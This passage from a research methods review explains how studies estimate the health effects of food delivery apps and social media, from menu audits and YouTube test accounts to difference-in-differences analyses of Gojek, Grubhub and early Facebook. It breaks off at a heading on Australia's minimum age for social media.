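Nutrition researchers study delivery apps more directly through menu audits. They open the app as a customer would, copy what it lists and classify the food.

Partridge, Gibson and colleagues (2020), in *Junk Food on Demand*, audited Uber Eats in 233 suburbs of Sydney and 186 suburbs of Auckland where more than 30% of residents were aged 15 to 34. They did not log in, so that earlier orders would not affect the results. They entered only the suburb's name, set delivery for between 6 and 6.30 pm, and copied the first ten outlets in the "popular near you" list. After removing duplicates, they had 1,074 outlets, with 5,769 menu items that the app marked as most popular. Dietitians sorted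 the items into core foods, such as vegetables, grains and lean meat, and discretionary foods, which are high in fat, sugar, salt or alcohol and not necessary for a healthy diet. They classified 85.9% of the items as discretionary.

The dietitians classified dishes from their names and descriptions alone, and counted doubtful ones as core. For example, they counted a pad thai as core because they could not know its fat content. The true share of discretionary items may therefore be higher, although they also counted diet drinks as discretionary, which would raise the measured share.

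Other audits covered whole menus rather than popular items. *The Public Health Implications of Online Food Delivery Platforms* (Gupta, Bennett and Peeters, 2026) reviews an analysis of 13,841 Uber Eats items in Sydney, of which over 80% were discretionary. A similar study in New Zealand found that 73% of 25,877 items were discretionary, and that discretionary items had twice the odds of being labelled "most popular" (95% interval 1.7 to 2.2). Twice the odds does not always mean twice the chance. If 10% of core items had the label, for example, about 18% of discretionary items would have it. Discretionary items also had 1.7 times the odds of having a photo and 4.6 times the odds of being part of a value bundle.

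These results show that the apps promoted unhealthy food more than healthy food, but not how this affected anyone's diet. The audits counted dishes on menus, not meals that people ate, so a pizzeria with ninety combinations of toppings adds ninety items, however few it sells. The "most popular" label presumably reflects past orders. It may lead customers to choose unhealthy food, or it may only show that they already did, and an audit on one evening cannot tell which.

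Logging out makes the audit repeatable, but the auditor then sees only the recommendations a stranger would get. This leaves out personalisation, the part of the system that the three-year trial would test. Auditing what real customers are shown would require data from their own screens or the company's logs.

Some of the studies that Gupta and colleagues review improve on the basic method. Researchers in Thailand analysed meals in a laboratory rather than relying on descriptions. A Brazilian team followed promotions for 16 weeks, which gives better evidence of repeated exposure than a single visit, and found that most of the 1,593 promoted items were unhealthy. In Britain, an analysis of Just Eat menus found less healthy food in more deprived areas. Studies that link menus to weight therefore need to account for deprivation, which affects health in many other ways.

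### Test accounts and cumulative exposure

Video feeds have no fixed list of items to copy, so outsiders create accounts, give them a viewing history and record what the platform recommends. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak used this method to measure cumulative exposure on YouTube. They checked in May 2025 that their training videos were still online and presented the work in 2026, so they tested a fairly recent version of the site.

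Each test account was an automated browser that first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. None, a quarter or half of these videos were harmful. In each of the 30 rounds that followed, software collected YouTube's recommendations and flagged those that seemed to involve physical harm, sexual harm, or hate and harassment. The account then picked a video, with a higher chance of picking one near the top, and that video became part of its history for the next round. Some accounts used a tool that moved flagged videos down the list or replaced them before the account chose. The study ran 1,000 accounts for each of 18 combinations of history, tool and part of the site.

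The researchers defined cumulative harmful exposure as a proportion:

cumulative harmful exposure = harmful videos recommended in all rounds / all videos recommended in all rounds

Measuring cumulative exposure can reveal differences that comparing only the first and last rounds would miss. Moving harmful videos down the "Up Next" queue beside a playing video did not significantly affect the change between the first and last rounds. But it lowered cumulative exposure from 1.06% to 0.80% for accounts whose history was one-quarter harmful videos.

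On the homepage, without any tool, the harmful share rose by 2.5 percentage points for accounts with a clean history and by 0.6 points for those whose history was a quarter harmful. It fell by 1.7 points for accounts whose history was half harmful. The accounts thus moved towards a common level instead of being shown more and more harmful videos. But they chose videos by position and had no tastes of their own, so they could not reproduce the feedback loop between taste and recommendation that might develop in a person. Counterfactual bots imitate a person more closely because they start from a real user's history.

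The measure covers what YouTube recommended, not what anyone saw. Li and colleagues counted the harmful videos in YouTube's original list even when their tool had replaced all of them before the account chose a video. The measure is also a proportion, so it doesn't reflect how much people watch. If 1% of videos are harmful, someone who watches 20 videos a day gets 73 harmful ones a year, while someone who watches 200 a day gets 730. To estimate a dose, researchers would have to combine the proportion with logs of real viewing.

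The accounts were also signed out, although they kept their cookies. The software judged videos only by their titles and descriptions. False alarms matter when harmful videos are rare. If the software flags 1% of all videos, and 0.5% of all videos are flagged wrongly, half of its flags are mistakes. The comparison between accounts with and without the tool is more reliable than the absolute levels, because the same software judged the videos for both groups.

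### Recording outcomes

Health surveys can cover weight, sleep and mood across a whole population, including people who have never used the platform. Respondents don't need to know what caused a symptom, which helps when the cause may be too gradual to notice. However, many surveys sample different people each time, so they can show that average mood fell but not whose mood fell. They also measure exposure poorly. Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, note that public health surveys such as the American Youth Risk Behavior Survey have included questions about social media only sporadically.

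Purchase records are much closer to the recommendation. They give the date and the item, and can reveal a change within weeks. If researchers use purchases to predict weight, purchases become a surrogate outcome, an early measure used in place of one that takes too long to observe. The records do not show who ate the food or how much was thrown away. One company's records also leave out the rest of the diet, including any phone orders that the app replaced.

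Researchers can use medical registers to follow millions of people for decades with few dropouts, and in the Nordic countries they can link the registers to other records through personal identity numbers. Registers are well suited to serious outcomes such as diabetes or a hospital stay for self-harm, but poor at detecting small changes, such as a gain of half a kilogram, that do not lead to a diagnosis. They also count treatment rather than illness, so if waiting lists grow, fewer teenagers may enter the register with depression even though no fewer are depressed.

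Some surveys ask users about bad experiences they have had on a platform. According to court documents that Lubin and colleagues cite, Instagram surveyed a random sample of users about the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 21% had seen content that made them feel worse about themselves, 19% had received unwanted sexually explicit content and 8% had seen content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. Outsiders can run such surveys too. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks about each platform separately so that it can compare them.

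These surveys can pick up content that breaks no rule, but only if the user noticed it was unpleasant. Someone whose feed keeps them up ten minutes later each night has nothing to report. A single survey also cannot show whether bad experiences accumulate in the same people. If 21% of teenagers feel worse about themselves in a given week, they may be the same fifth all year, or nearly every teenager may feel this way at some point. Surveying the same people repeatedly would distinguish the two patterns, and the first would be a much more worrying sign of slow harm.

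### Two figures for bullying

Platforms usually publish prevalence, the share of content views that are of material that breaks their rules. They estimate it by having trained raters check a random sample of views. According to Lubin and colleagues, Facebook once reported that 0.08% of views were of content that broke its bullying and harassment policy, while 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds said in surveys that they had been bullied within a seven-day period.

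Facebook's figure is a share of views and the surveys' figures are shares of teenagers, so the gap between them is not by itself evidence that Facebook hid the problem. A tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. If 8 in every 10,000 views break the rule and these views are spread at random, someone who sees 146 items in a week has an 11% chance of seeing at least one that breaks it (1 − 0.9992¹⁴⁶ ≈ 0.11). At 1,000 items, the chance is 55%.

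The calculation doesn't fully reconcile the figures, because seeing a post that bullies someone is different from being the victim. Bullying is also not spread at random, and a rater may miss an insult that only classmates would understand. The platforms may differ too, since 11% is also the figure for bullying in Instagram's own survey.

Lubin and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to definitions, because company policies may not cover what users experience as harmful. Prevalence responds to product changes more quickly than survey answers do, and it is easier to collect. But its design makes it a poor measure of slow harm, because each item that contributes to the harm may be within the rules.

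### Asking for platform data under Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, of which the European Commission has designated about 25. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts that anyone can view (Article 40(12)), and to a national regulator for data that is not public (Article 40(4)). The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, lists personalised recommendation histories among the non-public data that researchers can request. These histories would show what the system recommended to each user, which the other sources can only approximate.

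The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which the Act says include serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually decides on applications for data access. Its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, sets seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that the data and time frames they request are necessary and proportionate, study systemic risk, and publish their results free of charge.

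The regulators opened the application portal on 28 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied that day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 election (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). On 19 February 2026 they learned that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because they had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. The regulator also found that they had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames they had requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

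Others have not yet done better. Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access by then. There was still no approval under Article 40(4) in mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which cites a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

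Research on slow harm will probably be among the harder cases because it needs several years of data, which makes the time frame more difficult to justify, and has to link recommendations to the health of identifiable people. According to Bruns, each platform also requires a separate application, although several apps may affect a person's sleep at once. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' internal A/B tests, which already randomise exposure.

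Access to public data has advanced further, mostly through enforcement, although public data doesn't show what a particular person saw. The Commission found that X had broken Article 40(12) by restricting who could apply, delaying reviews and blocking scraping (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). In a case against X, a court also confirmed that researchers can sue for public data in the country where they are based (Tech Policy Press, *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data*).

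Britain has no equivalent procedure in operation. A 2025 law allows the government to create one, but a taskforce still found significant barriers in its final report, published in September 2026 (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The taskforce proposes an independent body that would obtain data from platforms and pass it to researchers, but setting it up will take time.

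Food delivery apps may fall outside Article 40. DoorDash's 56 million monthly users include those of its large American business, so its subsidiary Wolt is unlikely to reach the threshold of 45 million users in the EU. Outsiders studying Wolt's ranking would need the company's cooperation or customers willing to share their screens and orders.

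## Comparing places before and after a platform arrives

Researchers can often find out when a platform reached each town, even without records of what each person saw. If health surveys covered those towns before and after, researchers can compare the change in towns that got the platform with the change over the same period in towns that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, avoids one weakness of the British takeaway survey by Cummins and colleagues, which compared people who chose to use the apps with people who didn't.

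*Impact of Super Apps on the Nutrition Transition* (Elmira and Suryahadi, 2025) used the method to study body weight in Indonesia. The apps Gojek and Grab, which combine food delivery with motorbike taxis and other services, expanded rapidly there from 2015. By March 2018, at least one of them operated in 158 of the country's 497 districts, which left 339 for comparison. The weight data came from a national health survey that covered nearly 600,000 adults aged 19 to 65 in 2013, before the expansion, and a similar number in 2018. The survey drew a new sample each time, so the study tracks districts rather than individuals.

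### Subtracting one change from another

In the districts that got the apps, obesity rose from about 7% of adults in 2013 to about 12% in 2018. The apps cannot explain the whole rise, because obesity also rose in the other districts, from about 6% to about 9%. Comparing the two groups only in 2018 would also be misleading, because the gap between them was 2.38 percentage points that year but had already been 1.40 points in 2013.

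Difference-in-differences deals with both problems in one calculation:

estimated effect = change in districts with the apps − change in districts without them

This equals the growth in the gap, 2.38 − 1.40 = 0.98. Obesity therefore rose by about one point more where the apps arrived.

The subtraction cancels out any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lasting regional taste for sweeter food, and anything that affected all districts equally, such as a national change in food prices. It does not remove the effect of other changes that were larger in one group than in the other.

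### Would the gap have stayed the same?

The apps caused the extra point only if obesity would have risen by the same number of points in both groups without the apps. This is the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can confirm it, because nobody can observe those 158 districts in 2018 without the apps.

The result also depends on whether "parallel" means equal points or equal proportions, because the two groups started with different levels of obesity. In the districts without the apps, obesity rose by about half, from 6% to 9%. If it would have risen by half everywhere without the apps, the gap would still have grown from 1.40 to about 2.1 points, and the apps' effect would be only about 0.3 points. Because the published percentages are rounded, the effect on this scale could be anywhere from zero to about half a point.

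Researchers can at least check whether the groups were changing in parallel before the platform arrived. As a placebo test, Elmira and Suryahadi repeated their calculation for 2007 to 2013, when the apps could not have had an effect. They found no significant difference in average BMI, waist size, obesity or underweight, but overweight had risen less in the districts that later got the apps. If that trend had continued, it would have made the apps look less harmful than they were, but it still suggests that the two groups were not changing in parallel.

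The outcomes that passed offer limited reassurance. The estimated effects of the apps are about as large as the margin of error, so a false trend of the same size could easily have passed as "not significant". The test also relies on two surveys six years apart, and it could not detect a divergence that began in 2014.

### Adjusting for where the companies launched

Gojek and Grab favoured large, urban districts when choosing where to launch, particularly on Java and Bali. The district characteristics that Elmira and Suryahadi examined account for 63% of the variation in where the apps launched. Those districts may also have been gaining fast-food chains and desk jobs during the same years.

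The study adjusts for this with two models. The first estimates how likely each district was to get an app, based on its characteristics, and the study then counts districts without apps more heavily if they resembled those with them. The second uses the districts without apps to predict how body weight would have changed in a district with similar characteristics if it had no app. Statisticians call the combination doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either model is correct. It fails if both are wrong, or if both leave out something important.

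| Outcome in 2018 | Adjusted effect of the apps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average BMI | +0.16 | −0.02 to 0.34 |
| Overweight (BMI above 25) | +1.4 points | −0.6 to 3.4 |
| Obesity (BMI above 30) | +0.9 points | −0.1 to 1.9 |
| Overweight, Asian cut-off (above 23) | +1.2 points | −0.6 to 3.0 |
| Obesity, Asian cut-off (above 27) | +0.4 points | −1.0 to 1.8 |

Each 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about two published standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to sampling. All five estimates suggest higher weight, but all five intervals include zero. The results for BMI and obesity are significant only at the 10% level, which one in ten comparisons would reach even if the apps had no effect. The other three results are not significant even at that level. For someone 1.60 metres tall, 0.16 BMI points is about 400 grams.

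Doctors often use the lower cut-offs for Asian populations, who face health risks at a lower BMI. Elmira and Suryahadi think the apps had no significant effect on these measures because the apps mainly affect people who are already heavy. Their separate analysis of individuals supports this, since the effects start around the 40th percentile of BMI and grow from there. However, the intervals in the table overlap so much that the difference between the cut-offs could easily be chance.

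The results for cities are much stronger. Average BMI rose by 0.60 points more in cities with the apps than in cities without them (95% interval 0.24 to 0.95), and the obesity rate rose by 2.2 percentage points more. For someone 1.60 metres tall, 0.60 BMI points is about 1.5 kg. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages over users and non-users. If half of adults used the apps and only they gained weight as a result, the average gain per user would be about 3 kg, in at most a little over three years. That is possible, but it is large enough to raise the suspicion that something else was also changing in those cities.

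### What else came with the apps

Even if the apps caused the weight gain, food delivery may not have been the reason. The apps' motorbike taxis could reduce walking, and work as a driver could raise a family's income. Elmira and Suryahadi tried to isolate food delivery by splitting the districts with apps into 41 that had food delivery by 2018 and 117 that did not. BMI rose by 0.57 points more in the districts with food delivery than in districts with no app. In the districts with an app but no food delivery, it rose by only 0.10 points more than in districts with no app, a difference that was not statistically significant.

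This is weaker evidence against food delivery than it seems, because the companies introduced the feature mainly in cities. The comparison may only reflect the difference between cities and other districts. The districts without the feature also had some food delivery, since picking up meals and driving customers to restaurants were already among the most common uses of the apps before the feature existed.

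The study found no significant change in moderate physical activity, but the data are too imprecise to settle the question. The interval runs from about 17% less activity to 21% more.

Spending data support a link with food, but income may have been responsible. In districts with the apps, weekly food spending per person rose by about 6% relative to other districts. Spending on prepared food rose by 9%, on meat by 10% and on fruit by 19%. However, total spending rose by 8%, which suggests people had more money, either because of the apps or because the companies picked places that were becoming richer.

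Energy intake rose by about 31 kcal a day, again significant only at the 10% level. That increase would eventually add about 1.3 kg by the rule of thumb from Hall and colleagues' metabolic model, so a gain of 400 grams in the first few years is at least plausible.

A platform can also change the food supply for people who never install it. Liu (2025), in *Space and Cyberspace*, found that the arrival of delivery platforms in American cities increased demand for retail space. If that means more restaurants, it affects people who walk past them, and a comparison of places includes this effect.

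Effects can also cross district borders. If residents of a district without the apps ordered food from the next one, or worked there as drivers, the comparison group was partly exposed and the estimated effect is too small. When Elmira and Suryahadi accounted for the distance between districts, the obesity estimate hardly changed. But they adjusted for only two district characteristics in this analysis, and the estimated effect on BMI was 0.03, a fifth of the main result. The BMI estimate therefore depends heavily on which adjustments the researchers make.

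The study gives some evidence that the apps raised weight in Indonesian cities and weak evidence that they did so nationally. It covers the apps of 2015 to 2018 and compares having them with not having them. It does not estimate how the order in which the apps listed restaurants affected anyone.

### Less cooking in the United States

In *Cooking or Clicking*, Babar, Adeli and Greenwood (2025) used Grubhub's entry into American counties between 2005 and 2019 to study whether food delivery adds to or replaces what people ate before. They found that people spent less time cooking at home after Grubhub arrived, but did not change how much they dined out.

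Grubhub at first only listed restaurants, and began adding its own delivery service in 2015. According to the online appendix by Babar and colleagues, the listings had no measurable effect on cooking time. Delivery reduced it by 5.7 minutes a day (standard error 1.9), from an average of about an hour. The Star's *How food delivery Is reshaping mealtime* (2026) reported this as residents spending 9% less time cooking each day, but the average covers only people who cooked on the day of the survey. The share of people who cooked at all did not fall.

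The cooking result passed a placebo test. When Babar and colleagues pretended that delivery had started one or two years earlier than it did, they found effects close to zero. But when they accounted for the arrival of Uber Eats, a competitor, the estimate for Grubhub fell to 4.6 minutes and was no longer significant. Some of the change may therefore be due to delivery apps in general, though this distinction matters less for public health than for evaluating Grubhub itself.

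The evidence on weight is much less convincing. Average BMI rose by about 1.4% in the year Grubhub began delivering, but the estimates for the second and third years after that were close to zero, and none of the four later years showed a significant rise. BMI also differed significantly six years before delivery began, which delivery could not have caused. A slow cumulative harm should grow with exposure, so a rise that disappears within two years looks more like chance or some other local change.

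Babar said in an interview (Becker, 2026, *How Food Delivery Apps Are Reshaping Mealtime*) that the results come from the early years of online delivery. Many people first used these services during the pandemic, after the period the study covers.

### Healthier groceries online

Buying food online can also improve diets. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income Americans money for groceries, and recipients became able to spend it online at different times in different states. New York was first, in April 2019. The pandemic sped up adoption elsewhere, and 46 states and Washington DC had joined by September 2020.

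These dates are better for research than those in Indonesia in one respect, because they depended partly on the order in which states applied and on how quickly payment companies updated their systems, neither of which has much to do with diet.

Kuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP online purchasing and the healthfulness of food purchases*, studied the change using the grocery purchases of about 79,000 American households a month. They scored how closely the purchases matched official dietary recommendations. Among SNAP households, the average score rose by 0.114 points, or about 2%, relative to the comparison group. The improvement came from healthier types of food, while purchases of less healthy types did not change significantly.

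The size of the improvement is hard to explain, however. The share of SNAP households that shopped online in a given month rose by only 1.01 percentage points. If online shopping caused the whole improvement, the scores of those extra shoppers must have risen by an average of 0.114 / 0.0101, or about 11 points, which is more than twice the average score of 5.06. Researchers can check any intention-to-treat estimate this way, by dividing the average effect by the share of people whose behaviour changed and asking whether the result is believable.

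One possible explanation is that the data missed a lot of online shopping. Another is the comparison group, which was mostly households that did not receive SNAP, rather than SNAP households in states that had yet to join. The pandemic may have changed the two groups' shopping differently. Kuan and colleagues got similar results when they compared SNAP households with other low-income households and when they accounted for emergency increases in benefits, but neither check fully removes the problem.

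*From Food Deserts to Fresh Food* (He and Li, 2025) found that the programme raised low-income households' consumption of fresh food by 7.1%, but had very little effect where online grocery delivery was limited. One would expect this pattern if online shopping were the cause, although areas with little delivery also differ in other ways.

SNAP generally does not pay for hot or prepared food, so these results don't contradict those from Indonesia. They suggest that a platform's effect on diet depends largely on what it sells.

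### When places join at different times

The analysis of weight in Indonesia used one survey before the apps arrived and one after. With data from many years and places that joined at different times, economists long relied on a two-way fixed-effects regression:

outcome = place effect + period effect + β × platform present + error

The place effects account for lasting differences between places, and the period effects account for changes common to all of them. β is the estimated effect of the platform. This estimate can be badly wrong when the effect grows over time, even though the method looks like a natural extension of difference-in-differences.

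Suppose an app adds 200 grams to average weight for every year a town has it, and nothing else affects weight. The table shows the total gain in grams by the end of each year.

| Town | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (app arrives at the start of year 1) | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| B (app arrives at the start of year 2) | 0 | 0 | 200 |

In year 1, town A gains 200 grams and town B gains nothing, so comparing them gives the correct effect of 200 grams. In year 2, the regression uses town A as the comparison for town B, although A already has the app. Both towns gain 200 grams that year, so the app seems to have no effect on B. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives β = 100 grams. The true effects are 200 grams in year 1 and 400 grams in year 2 for town A, and 200 grams in year 2 for town B, which average 267 grams.

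A feedback loop could make the error worse. If town A gained 300 grams in its second year, the year 2 comparison would give −100 grams, as if the app had made people in town B thinner. This bias can arise only if the app's effect differs between places or does not happen all at once, so it is a particular danger for research on slow cumulative harm.

Callaway and Sant'Anna published one solution in 2021. Their estimator sorts places into cohorts that got the platform at the same time. For each cohort and each later period, it calculates a separate effect:

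effect = change in the cohort since just before the platform arrived − change over the same time in places still without it

The estimator compares places that have the platform only with places that don't have it at the time. It then averages the separate effects, for example by how long each place has had the platform. If the example also included a town C that never got the app and stayed at zero, the estimator would give effects of 200 grams after one year and 400 grams after two, with an average of 267, while the ordinary regression would still give only 200.

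Elmira and Suryahadi applied this estimator to annual data on food spending and found that the effect kept growing in the years after the apps launched. Babar and colleagues tried a different method, which estimates the place and period effects in a separate first step. With this method, they estimated that time spent cooking fell by 7.1 minutes instead of 5.7.

These methods still depend on parallel trends, and they need places that don't yet have the platform. Without town C, the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator would not work for year 2, because no town would be left for comparison. A fast rollout therefore limits how long researchers can follow a slow harm. Once a platform is everywhere, researchers need other sources of variation, such as people who move.

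### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Users needed a college email address, so students could not join before their college had access.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, collected the dates on which Facebook arrived at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its home page. The American College Health Association matched the dates to its student health surveys from 2000 to 2008 and removed the colleges' names. The main analysis uses about 360,000 responses. It combines answers about symptoms, such as hopelessness and exhaustion, and about diagnosis and treatment into one index of poor mental health.

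The index rose by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived (standard error 0.033). Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, and to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

About 85% of students at colleges with access had a Facebook profile, so the intention-to-treat effect is averaged over few non-users. It also includes interference, such as the effect on a student without an account whose friends now organise their social lives on Facebook. Experiments that pay individuals to leave a platform miss most of this interference, because the participants' friends stay on it.

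The effect appears to build up over time. Using the newer estimators designed for staggered dates, Braghieri and colleagues found no clear difference in trends before Facebook arrived and a growing effect afterwards. The usual regression, with a separate estimate for each semester, showed a fairly flat line, as expected from the example of the two towns. But the newer estimators could follow the effect for only two semesters after the semester of arrival, because by then no colleges were left for comparison.

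To study longer exposure, Braghieri and colleagues compared students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had been exposed to Facebook for one full semester and a final-year student for more than three. Mental health was worse among students with longer exposure, and five semesters of access raised the chance of being in therapy for depression by about half. This comparison assumes that the difference between younger and older students would have stayed the same without Facebook, but it doesn't require different colleges to have parallel trends.

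Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American college students between 2000 and 2019. This estimate is much more speculative than their main result. It assumes that Facebook's effect did not change over those years and did not accumulate, and they acknowledge that their own results cast doubt on the second assumption.

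### Harvard compared with community colleges

Facebook started with elite universities and reached many less selective institutions, including community colleges, much later. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, argues that this makes the parallel trends assumption doubtful. For privacy reasons, the researchers knew only the semester in which each college got access, which divides the colleges into four groups. Much of the clean comparison between colleges with and without Facebook comes from the first and last groups, which are the least alike.

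Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed. The gap between them and the last group was about as large as the effect the study attributes to Facebook. Difference-in-differences subtracts this gap, but Eckles asks why two groups that started out so different should have changed by equal amounts. As with obesity in Indonesia, they might have changed in equal proportions instead. Students at elite universities may also have adopted other internet services sooner.

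Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Leaving out the last group also makes the result non-significant. The evidence is much weaker without the comparison that is hardest to defend. These results don't show that the effect is zero, or even that it differs from 0.085, as Eckles himself points out. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin agree that the two estimates are statistically compatible.

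Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that leaving out the first group could make the average effect look too small. Students in that group had characteristics associated with a higher risk of mental illness and had used Facebook the longest, so they may have suffered the most harm. Eckles accepts this as an argument about the size of the average effect. But he is asking whether Facebook caused the difference at all, and the first group's higher initial risk makes it harder to compare with the others. He discloses that he previously worked for Facebook and Twitter and received research funding from Meta.

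Eckles's argument is stronger. The reply explains why the estimate might fall without the first group even if Facebook was harmful, but it gives no independent reason to believe that mental health at elite universities and community colleges would have changed in parallel without Facebook. The study's best evidence is its comparison of students within the same college, which Eckles acknowledges but does not assess. Together, the results make it more likely than not that early Facebook harmed some students' mental health, but there is considerable doubt about how much.

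Recommendations had little to do with students feeling worse. Eckles points out that Facebook at that time had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content. Braghieri and colleagues think the cause was students comparing themselves with classmates, which doesn't require software that ranks posts. The study therefore measures the effect of access to a social network, and its figure of 0.085 does not apply to TikTok or Facebook's current feed.

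The same design could measure the effect of a recommender if the recommender itself arrived in different places at different times. A delivery company could introduce personalised ranking in one city after another while keeping restaurants, prices and discounts the same. If it chose the order by lottery, researchers would also have a much better reason to assume parallel trends.

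## Using moves, age limits and sudden changes in rules

After a platform has reached every town, people's exposure to it still changes when they move house or reach a minimum age, and when a company or government changes the rules. Researchers can treat any of these events as a quasi-experiment if it changed people's exposure and nothing else relevant.

### People who move

If the food on offer in an area shapes what people eat, their diets should change when they move, but if diet depends mainly on taste, they should keep eating much as they did before. Comparing the same people before and after a move removes the influence of lasting tastes. The comparison still assumes that the diets of people who move to different kinds of area would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

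Zhang, Fan and colleagues used this design in *Cyber Food Swamps* (2025), with data from one of China's largest delivery platforms. Among 850,000 Beijing customers who ordered between January 2017 and May 2018, they found 1,892 whose usual delivery location had shifted, by an average of 11.7 km. They counted an area as high in fast food if more than 20% of the restaurants that delivered there sold it. Of the 1,892 customers, 208 moved from a low area to a high one and 246 moved the other way. The rest moved between areas of the same kind and served as comparison groups.

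A statistical model used the comparison groups to forecast what share of the movers' orders would have gone to fast-food restaurants if their surroundings had not changed. The actual share was 1.6% above the forecast after a move to an area with more fast food, and 7.6% below it after a move to an area with less. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 502 people in 2024, the figures were 0.2% above and 9.6% below.

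These effects are small. Over the 100 days after a move towards fast food, the daily gaps between the actual and forecast shares averaged about half a percentage point and added up to 0.46. The 1.6% therefore seems to be a relative change in a share of about 29%. A customer who orders three times a month, roughly the average in the 2018 data, would buy one extra fast-food meal every six years. After the reverse move, the same customer would buy one fewer about every 14 months.

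The results are also less certain than they look in the graphs. The shaded bands show 50% intervals, which would miss the true value half the time even if the model were perfect. The usual 95% intervals would be almost three times as wide.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that moving to healthier surroundings helps more than moving to unhealthy ones harms, but their data cannot distinguish this from another explanation. Everyone who switched between the two kinds of area may have been cutting back on fast food by 3% anyway, relative to the comparison groups, while the area made a difference of 4.6% in either direction. That would also produce the 1.6% rise and 7.6% fall in the results. The same calculation for 2024 gives a general fall of 4.7% and an area effect of 4.9%.

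People don't move at random, so a general fall is plausible. Someone who gets a better-paid job may move to a different district and start buying better food. In 2018, fast food made up 32% of orders among low-income customers and 26% among high-income ones. Some of the "moves" may also have been changes of office, or switches from ordering lunch at work to ordering dinner at home. A change in diet that begins before the move is a clear sign that this design has failed.

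In the Beijing study, Zhang and colleagues measured which restaurants were available in each area, not the order in which the app listed them, so the study does not measure the effect of the recommender. Personalised ranking may have weakened the effect of moving, because an app that learns from past orders can keep recommending the kind of food a customer bought at the old address.

American research on grocery shops found even less influence from people's surroundings. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019) studied households that moved to healthier neighbourhoods and neighbourhoods where a supermarket opened. They concluded that local surroundings do not contribute meaningfully to the gap in diet between rich and poor. In a summary for Route Fifty, *Eliminating Food Deserts Won’t Help Poorer Americans Eat Healthier* (2019), the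 researchers reported that more than 1,000 supermarkets opened between 2004 and 2016 in areas that had lacked one, and that what people bought barely changed.

The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues counted only orders through one app, and a small change in those orders could leave the rest of a person's diet unchanged. The American study's conclusion is about inequality, so it doesn't rule out an effect that is the same for rich and poor.

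To study a recommender this way, researchers need places where the same app ranks items differently. If a delivery company used personalised ranking in some cities and sorted by distance in others, researchers could follow customers who moved between the two kinds of city and compare them with customers who moved between cities with the same ranking. How quickly orders changed after the move would also help researchers estimate how long the old ranking's influence lasts.

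### Thresholds of age and distance

A regression discontinuity design uses a rule that treats people differently on either side of a cut-off. If a platform admits people at 16, someone a week past their sixteenth birthday can join and someone a week short of it cannot, although the two are otherwise much alike. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of people below the cut-off and another to those of people above it. The gap between the lines at the cut-off is the estimated effect of the rule. The estimate is correct only if, without the rule, the outcome would have changed smoothly with age.

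Researchers can check for two warning signs. An unusually large number of people just past the cut-off suggests some of them cheated to get there. A jump in something the rule could not have changed, such as parents' income, suggests the two groups differed to begin with.

Food researchers have used distance in a similar way. *The effect of fast food restaurants on obesity and weight gain* (Currie, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2010) studied three million Californian pupils, typically aged 14 or 15. A fast-food restaurant within a tenth of a mile (160 metres) of the school raised the obesity rate by 5.2% in relative terms, for example from 30% to about 31.6%. A restaurant a quarter of a mile away had no discernible effect.

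This is not a true regression discontinuity, because no rule takes effect at 160 metres. The design assumes that although fast-food chains may choose a neighbourhood for reasons related to its residents' weight, they do not choose the exact street for those reasons. To test this, Currie and colleagues checked whether weight was associated with restaurants that did not sell fast food, or with sites where a fast-food restaurant would open later. They found no association with either, which makes it less likely that chains chose the locations because the people nearby were already heavier.

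The estimated effect on calorie intake was about ten times as large for pupils as for pregnant women who lived near fast food, perhaps because adults can travel more easily. Home delivery makes a distance of 160 metres matter much less, but it creates new boundaries, because a restaurant may deliver to one street and not the next. Comparing homes on either side of such a boundary could show the effect of availability.

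Ranking also creates cut-offs. The last restaurant on an app's first screen and the first one below it may have nearly identical scores, so comparing how many orders each receives shows how much position matters. This comparison requires the company's logs, and it measures an effect on a single choice rather than on health.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

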